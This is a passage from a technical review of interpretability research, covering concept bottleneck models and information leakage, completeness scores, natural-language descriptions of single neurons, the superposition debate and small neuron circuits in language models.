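- **Jointly:** both learn at once, minimising the prediction error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the balance between the two.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, and found it about as accurate as ordinary networks. If the model misses a red wing, an expert can also correct that score, and f will recompute the species. Such corrections substantially improved accuracy.

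### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose a model has to decide whether a dSprites image shows an ellipse, and "heart" is the only concept on its list. Hearts, ellipses and squares are equally common. The true label rules out the hearts but can't separate ellipses from squares, so a model that used only the label would be right at most two thirds of the time. However, g usually produces a "soft" score, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence. Since ellipses are rounded, they might look slightly more like hearts than squares do:

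| Shape | True label for "heart" | Soft score | Correct answer to "ellipse?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1 | 0.97 | No |
| Ellipse | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Square | 0 | 0.02 | No |

If f outputs "yes" whenever the score is between 0.05 and 0.5, it is always right. The concept score also appears perfectly accurate, because rounding it to 0 or 1 always gives the true label. But the model's explanation for classifying an image as an ellipse is that the image has a 10% chance of being a heart, which is no reason to call it an ellipse.

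This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms using mutual information. Task leakage occurs when a concept's score carries more information about the answer than the concept's true label does. In the example, the label carries 0.17 nats and the score 0.64. Inter-concept leakage occurs when one concept's score carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true label does.

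Leakage can also make corrections backfire. If an expert sees the ellipse's score of 0.10 and corrects it to 0, f will change its answer from "yes" to "no".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a trained network's soft concept scores, meaning its estimated probabilities for each concept, can carry information that the concept labels don't. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels are "no" for every remaining image, so a model relying on the labels would be right 50% of the time. Using the soft scores, the model was right 69% of the time.

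Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a soft score depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it partly reflects where the image lies relative to the others. The score for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The concepts can even be meaningless. In another experiment, the researchers drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" as whether an image lay on a particular side of a boundary. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

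| Random concepts | Accuracy from true 0-or-1 labels (%) | Accuracy from soft scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99% accuracy. High accuracy through a concept layer is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are closely related to the task.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

Joint training could cause leakage, because it favors a g that puts task-relevant information into the scores, but scores can also leak without it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the odd-or-even model sequentially, so g had finished learning before training on the task began, and the scores still leaked information.

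Another idea is to add spare, unlabelled slots for whatever the list omits, in the hope that the labelled slots will stay pure. To test this, the researchers generated points with three independent coordinates and asked whether at least two were positive. The model had labels only for the signs of the first two. Those signs settle the answer unless they differ, in which case it depends on the third coordinate. True labels for the first two therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained model with two slots reached an AUROC of 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third coordinate through slots labelled for the other two. Each slot predicted the third sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, where a pure slot would score 0.5.

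Adding a spare slot reduced this to just under 0.7. The spare slot didn't reliably represent the missing concept. Its AUROC for the third sign averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs.

A third remedy, concept whitening, makes the dimensions of the concept layer uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three concepts about digits from any of the dimensions. Uncorrelated variables can still be closely related, as in the symmetric relationship between a star's radial velocity and a latent value. The method also checks purity on a single summary number per concept, while the rest of the network receives a richer representation.

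Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the heart example, but it isn't a general solution either. The 100 random concepts gave 78% accuracy even as exact 0-or-1 labels, because many yes-or-no answers together reveal roughly where an image lies. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using the soft scores to check the list instead. If the soft scores predict the answer much better than the rounded ones, the list probably needs different or finer concepts.

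### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) treats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. A model that learned "4" and "5" from images of those digits has no sensible way to score a 7. GlanceNets therefore check for images unlike the training data. Like an autoencoder, the network encodes each image and reconstructs it. It rejects the image if the encoding is too far from the typical encoding of every training class, or if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

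In the GlanceNet paper's version of the digit experiment, the concept layer learned only from 4s and 5s, and the test used the other digits. Leakage was measured as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model scored about 28%, and a GlanceNet about 2%. Another test used a dSprites task that depended on position, after training on images where position hardly varied. The ordinary model scored 80% and the GlanceNet close to zero.

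These figures are less impressive than they look, because the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digit images and the researchers gave each rejected image a random answer. Even if the model had classified all the others perfectly, its leakage score could not have exceeded about 15%. Without the rejection step, leakage was around 30%, slightly worse than for the ordinary model, even though GlanceNets also use training methods that encourage each latent number to follow a single property. Rejection is sensible when an input is unfamiliar, but it would not help in the heart example, where the ellipses and squares are ordinary training images.

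### Limiting what each score can carry

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025; ICLR 2026) attributes the problem to the training objective. Ordinary training requires each component to predict its concept but allows it to carry other information too. The paper's Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add a penalty for this extra information to the training loss. Ideally, once we know whether an image shows a heart, we should learn nothing else about the image from the "heart" score. Ellipses and squares would then get the same range of scores, and accuracy in the example would fall back to two thirds.

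*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related penalty on the information that the concept layer keeps about the input, while preserving what is relevant to the task. Preserving task-relevant information could work against removing task leakage, because the difference between an ellipse and a square is relevant to the task even though the concept "heart" doesn't cover it.

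Low leakage also doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four designs. One of them, ECBM, scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "linearity problem" lets recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. If g and f are both linear, they combine into a single linear step from the features to the answer. With enough concepts, that step can be any linear classifier, regardless of what the concepts are called.

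A more direct test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts, which is called leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in its tests, while a "label-free" model, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

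### Whether leakage is worth removing

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts can't be accurate. His main example is a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled activations. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model that had only the 22 concepts and had learned its two parts independently. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.94.

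He calls leakage "benign" if the extra components carry everything relevant that the list omits, and if the information about each listed concept stays in the component that an expert would correct. To encourage this, he trains the model to predict well when every listed concept has its true value. The leaky model still seemed to use the concepts sensibly. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for a species matched those of the model without the extra activations. For comparison, two copies of that model trained from different starting weights shared 4.5.

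Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that these conditions don't make corrections safe. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The part of the model that makes the prediction may have learned to combine a wrong concept score with the extra information, so correcting only the score can make the prediction worse. The proof uses constructed cases, but in their experiments, less complete lists were also associated with more harm. Training on fully corrected concepts didn't reliably help when an expert corrected only a few, which is more likely in practice. Penalizing any correction that increased the error reduced the harm substantially.

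I think Espinosa Zarlenga is right about accuracy, but his result also shows how little the 22 concepts explain.

 The 26-point gap between the two models is a rough measure of what that list leaves out for this task.

### Completeness for a task

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this kind of comparison into a score for networks that somebody has already trained. Their completeness score is

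η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_m − A_r)

where A_m is the model's accuracy, A_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_c is the best accuracy that one can get from the concept scores alone. To estimate A_c, they:

1. Measure how far each activation extends along each concept's direction, and set values below a threshold to zero.
2. Train a small network to rebuild the activations from these concept scores.
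3. Feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the original model and count the correct answers.

A completeness score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they recover the model's full accuracy. A TCAV score shows only whether a concept is related to the prediction, according to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022). Ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and together still fall far short of the model's full accuracy.

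Completeness is a property of the whole list. If the answer depends on a combination of two concepts, as with the property that was the product of two latent numbers, each concept can have a completeness of 0 alone while the pair has a completeness of 1. A low score can therefore mean that a list is missing only one concept.

Yeh and colleagues also search for directions that maximise completeness. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, they found four directions with a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8%. Two of the directions responded to negative phrases, often containing words such as "worst" and "not", and the other two responded to mostly positive phrases. Adding phrases typical of the first direction to the test reviews lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to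 0.103.

The completeness score of 0.97 shows that four directions are nearly enough to reproduce the network's verdicts, but doesn't show that they describe most of its latent space. The activations may also represent a film's genre or a reviewer's style, and the score measures only what affects the verdict. Similarly, if a network only classifies whether a dSprites image shows a heart, "heart" is a complete list of concepts, even if the layer also represents size, rotation and position. In the last layer of a two-class model, a single direction determines the answer, so a list containing only that direction would be complete or nearly so, but would reveal only what the model predicts.

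Leakage can also inflate the completeness score, because the score is calculated using soft concept scores and a flexible network to interpret them. Mahinpei and colleagues didn't calculate completeness, but their figures for 100 random concepts give (92.4 − 50) / (99 − 50), or about 0.87, in the same formula. Even when the score is high, showing that the concepts mean something therefore requires separate evidence. Yeh and colleagues note that if a list scores highly but makes no sense to people, the model may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

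### A factor for everything else

A complete description of a layer has to include the part that no concept covers. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) use a second network to translate a layer's activations into groups of numbers, called factors. Each listed concept has its own factor, and a residual factor holds all the remaining dimensions. Because the translation is reversible, the factors together retain everything in the activations, including whatever the list omits.

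The second network learns from pairs of images that share a concept, such as two images of the same digit. Training pushes the pair's values for that concept's factor to be similar and their values for all other factors to be unrelated. Before training, the researchers decide how many dimensions each factor gets, based on how strongly the original activations correlate across such pairs. For two networks trained on coloured MNIST digits, each with a 64-dimensional layer, the division was:

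| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The colour factor is smaller in the classifier than in the autoencoder, which is consistent with their tasks, since the autoencoder has to reproduce the colours and the classifier can ignore them. Esser and colleagues found that varying the classifier's colour factor hardly changed its answers, while varying its digit factor changed them readily.

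About half of the dimensions went to the residual in both networks, but this doesn't mean that half of the information is unexplained. The method always gives the residual the highest possible correlation score, so with two concepts the residual gets about a third of the dimensions even if the list is complete. A dimension can also carry a lot of information or hardly any.

Swapping factors between images helps show what the residual contains. In an autoencoder for animal faces, the only listed concept was the kind of animal. Esser and colleagues combined the animal factor from one image with the residual from another, and the decoder drew the first animal looking in the same direction as the second. In photographs of clothed people, with appearance as the listed concept, the residual contained the pose. Gaze direction and pose are ordinary concepts, so at least part of these residuals was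 unexplained only because nobody had listed those concepts.

### When a missing concept distorts the others

An omitted concept can also change how the listed ones relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller descends below the surface, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

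To look for such conflicts in a network's activations, the researchers train three models on them: a concept bottleneck model, which provides a direction for each listed concept; a sparse autoencoder, which provides unlabelled directions; and an ordinary classifier. They then measure the similarity between directions, from −1 to 1, giving more weight to changes that affect the classifier's answer. Two listed concepts r and l are "frustrated" by an unlabelled direction j if

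sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj × S_lj)

where Z_rl is the similarity between the two concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to j. For example, suppose the two distances have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and similarities of −0.7 and −0.5 to a direction for depth. The product is +0.35, which implies that the distances should rise and fall together, while their own similarity implies the opposite. The strength of the frustration is the size of the product, 0.35. For each pair of concepts, the method uses the unlabelled direction that gives the largest value.

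In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, frustration was significantly higher for the round one (p = 0.005). Ordinary similarity, which doesn't take the task into account, didn't differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12). Parisini and colleagues also generated 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how the hidden concepts related to the listed ones. Bottleneck models were less accurate when the hidden concepts conflicted with the relations among the listed ones than when they reinforced those relations. The ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the task was no harder.

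The evidence from real data is weaker. One test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, with positive and negative sentiment as the listed concepts. These tend to exclude each other, but both rise with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The other test involved telling gulls from terns in photographs. In both, adding the third concept to the list reduced the frustration between the first two, with p = 0.049, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This result comes from ten models trained on overlapping parts of the same data, and the researchers chose trios of concepts they already knew to conflict. The tests therefore show that the score can respond to a known omission, but not that it can help someone find an unknown one.

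Even a reliable test that used conflicts in the relations between listed concepts to find missing ones would find only some omissions. A missing concept creates no conflict if it is unrelated to the listed ones or reinforces the relations between them. In dSprites, for example, every combination of shape, size, rotation and position is equally common, so a list could omit most of these properties without creating a conflict.

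## Describing single neurons in words

Researchers can describe a latent unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing a sentence that fits them. The sentence may name a property that nobody would have thought to include in a list drawn up in advance. Researchers have done this mostly for neurons, because every network already has them, whereas someone has to search for directions or train a dictionary. Until recently, few neurons seemed to have a good description. Four studies from 2026 suggest that many more do, at least for the inputs on which they fire strongly.

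### Writing and scoring a description

Most of this work concerns the neurons in a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. An MLP block takes its input from the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that holds the sum of everything earlier parts of the model have produced. In many current models, a neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

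where x is the input and g and u are fixed lists of weights. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is another fixed list.

The factor SiLU(g · x) works as a gate. If g · x is 3, the factor is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and −5.7 when u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the factor is about −0.14, and the same two values of u · x give activations of about −0.3 and 0.3. A neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and researchers often describe these two "poles" separately.

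The usual automated procedure is:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Pick out the passages with the strongest activations.
3. Show them to another language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
4. Test the description on other passages.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of individual neurons. OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and called the descriptions imperfect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use descriptions from a 2024 project that generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the best-scoring one.

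There are three common ways to score a description. In detection, a judge model reads the description and some passages, then predicts which passages make the neuron fire. In simulation, a model uses the description to predict the activation at each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In the third method, a model writes new text from the description, and researchers check whether the neuron fires on it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a strict standard, under which a neuron represents a concept only if it activates on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others.

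A good simulation score doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that the description is "mentions of Colorado", but the neuron also fires on tornadoes:

| Text | Real activations | Simulated activations |
|---|---|---|
| She / drove / to / Denver / , / Colorado | 0, 0, 0, 6, 1, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 10 |
| A / tornado / hit / Kansas | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The correlation between real and simulated values is 0.99 on the Denver sentence alone. Adding the tornado sentence lowers it only to 0.92, although the description misses one of the neuron's two meanings. If the second meaning is rare, the test passages may not include it.

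In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that a single pass over the strong activations often misses a neuron's extra meanings. Their system breaks the activations into simple components, groups these into "modes", and revises each mode's description by checking it against the neuron. These descriptions correlated significantly better with the real activations than single-pass descriptions did.

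### Why neurons looked hopeless

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron's strongest activations can suggest a clear pattern in one collection of text and a different pattern in another. The image neuron that NetDissect labelled both "pool table" and "horse" is a similar case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the illusion among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

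In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two more discouraging results, both from 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, Bills and colleagues found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

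A low score can mean that a neuron has no short description or that the explainer failed to find one. By 2026, researchers had larger models to study, better explainers and different criteria for success. Comparing the 1.7% with the 2026 figures therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

### One main job per neuron

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, and published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. The informal essay presents a "working hypothesis". Its main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave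 similar results.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron fires most strongly on Donald Trump and more weakly on MAGA hats and people associated with him. Another fires on the *Titanic*, and more weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Raters could count each neuron as responding to one concept or several, depending on how strict they are. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons in some small samples were not arbitrary mixtures.

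The description of a neuron also depends on the tool used. An automated tool described the *Titanic* neuron as having unrelated functions, but Cammarata looked more closely and found that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata doesn't think the exact percentage matters much, and says that early reviewers "felt unanchored" without a rough number. On this view, the more important question is why several things share a neuron. That is a reasonable reply for the theory of neural networks, but for someone who wants to read a model through its neurons, it matters a lot whether a description covers the weak activations or only the strong ones.

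Goodfire also benefits commercially if neurons turn out to be readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent checks of the 90% figure. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a labelling study to test it.

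### Whether superposition explains the mixtures

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. If that is right, the features that share a neuron may have nothing in common except that they rarely occur together, and studying them together would reveal little.

Cammarata disputes this with evidence from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers found many of the early examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Afterward, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

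Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks represented broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, because the smallest networks should then have had the strangest mixtures.

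This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because it comes from changing the network and observing the result. But an image classifier's last layer has the unusually well-defined task of separating a fixed set of categories that people have already named. Most layers of a language model have no such set of categories to separate.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the original example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of these neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

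Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training that develop from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 and found that its least readable neurons had acquired related meanings too.

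People are good at finding connections after the fact. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which people could link because both have two round shapes side by side. A fairer test would mix the combinations that neurons actually respond to with random ones, and ask raters how closely the parts of each are related without telling them which are real.

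Even if the account is right, it explains how a neuron came to have its meanings but may not give a single description that covers them. People can't apply "iy, diy and do it yourself" to new cases as they can "striped", because they can't predict the next offshoot from the list.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a position between these two and expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. This is partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, all 32 layers share a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, while each layer has 14,336 neurons of its own.

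Another argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the clock-face example, two features present together each came back at half strength, and such errors would accumulate if every step of a computation used overlapping features. Linsefors thinks correcting them probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Finally, a method for splitting a model's weights into separate components finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

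If Linsefors is right, the neurons could be fairly easy to interpret even though the residual stream, which many probes and dictionaries describe, is not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models, and notes that observing polysemantic neurons doesn't establish it. For the same reason, finding that most neurons are easy to interpret wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream.

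*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, another early image classifier, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components. This fits Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy, but it also shows that not every trained network has readable neurons.

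### How much the strong activations do

If descriptions fit only the strong activations, it matters how much the model's predictions depend on those activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP neurons are grouped into experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9%.

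Suppose the loss was 2 nats per token. A rise of 2.9% would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. This change is small for one token, but over 100 tokens it would make the correct text about 330 times less probable. Damage to one ability can also exceed the average. Tigges and colleagues discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both factors in the neuron's formula are below zero. These activations are always weak because the gate is nearly closed.

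The result comes from one model, and the researchers left its "shared expert", which processes every token, untouched. In the reply to the Goodfire work, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule if the shared expert is counted. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

inneratom-ai then tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each one needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons fell as the models got larger. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose, however, because the larger models have so many more of them:

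| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Tigges and colleagues can fairly call neurons sparse, since most activations in their model matter little. But someone who wanted a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would need to understand about 286,000 neurons, and would still miss some of what the model does.

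### How well the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive them and which later neurons use them. The texts that activate a neuron need not share a topic. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more to the model's output than the rest. The others had only a few modes. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

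Grouping by connections makes sense because activations on two texts that seem unrelated may contribute to the same computation. But grouped this way, a neuron can have a single mode even if a reader sees several topics in its strongest passages, so the number of modes and the share of neurons with one obvious concept measure different things.

A clustering method may also find a dominant mode in almost anything, so the study includes baselines that use random directions, which mix many neurons together. If the method found equally clear modes in those directions, the modes would reflect the clustering method rather than the neurons.

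For the descriptions themselves, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote up what they found. The researchers then applied the three kinds of test:

- **Detection:** given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, where the comparison was with random text.
- **Simulation:** activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that the test could repair.
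- **Writing new text:** a model used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes detection relatively easy because it rarely has much to do with the description. The accuracy is also less impressive if the neuron seldom fires. Suppose the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 100. Among 100 ordinary passages, the judge would pick out about one correctly and five wrongly.

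The simulation result is more informative because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses. However, the test covers only strong activations, so the 73% is a share of the damage it could undo, not of all the damage from ablation. For example, if ablating a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the test could undo at most 8, the simulated activations would undo about 5.8.

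The result for new text goes beyond the examples the agents worked from. It shows that the described property is enough to activate the neuron, but other properties may also activate it.

Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which are also the ones that descriptions predict best. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the descriptions work on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rest on and suggests harder ones, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

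People often want to interpret a model because it may do something unexpected in an unfamiliar situation. testingthewaters proposes, as a minimum standard, that we should learn more about what the model will do from an explanation than from reading the prompt. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" could pass a detection test on ordinary text and still fail this standard.

The router in a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look more selective. inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons fire most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the inputs. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire studied,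 since its router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on it.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Descriptions based on strong activations cover what makes a neuron fire, but not what it does when it fires. Because a neuron's output vector w is fixed, the neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, in one direction for positive activations and in the opposite direction for negative ones. Shone and Dunlap therefore studied the vectors that neurons add, and translated them into words with the Jacobian lens, a method introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

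One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. The automated description of those inputs doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that neurons are simpler than they look when judged by their inputs, but it doesn't directly test Cammarata's 90% figure. The measure makes neurons look cleaner because it counts two unrelated triggers with the same output as one contribution. A readable contribution also need not be much of a concept. In the "John" example, the hacker's tool and the evangelist have little in common except the name.

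The researchers tested two other common objections to neurons. One is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, so the same vector might mean something different in another layer. But when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The other objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap did usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Spreading facts this way lets a model store far more facts than it has neurons, because the same neurons can take part in many combinations. For instance, 1,000 neurons can form 499,500 different pairs.

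### From labelled neurons to explained behaviour

Knowing what each neuron means does not explain how a model reaches an answer, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues searched for circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, the next word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does", not "do".

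They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct verb, and then replaced the activations of all neurons outside the circuit with their average values. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m_C − m₀) / (m_M − m₀)

where m_M is the full model's preference, m_C the preference with only the circuit intact, and m₀ the preference with every neuron replaced. For example, if these are 4, 3.6 and 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse, replacing only the circuit, which should remove the preference if the circuit contains everything that matters.

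About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier studies had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because they used the combined output of the MLP block instead of the individual activations. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the model applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately. Such a function generally rules out the free mixing of latent numbers that was possible in the scrambled encoder, which can lead training to favour some axes over others.

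In a more complex example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which means getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers chose 23 of them with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then strengthened or weakened each group. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer.

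One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 similar questions. In most of them, changing the neuron's strength alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Such a large effect from a single neuron would be surprising if neurons were arbitrary mixtures.

Still, the 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and the researchers selected them for their readable descriptions. Some of those descriptions fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The groups summarise what the neurons do in this question, which doesn't always match their individual descriptions.

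Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. They say their later system, which traces and describes circuits automatically, largely addresses this.

Practical tests show how useful the labels are without a full circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models' behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

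## Sparse autoencoders: the unexplained remainder and the question of unique features

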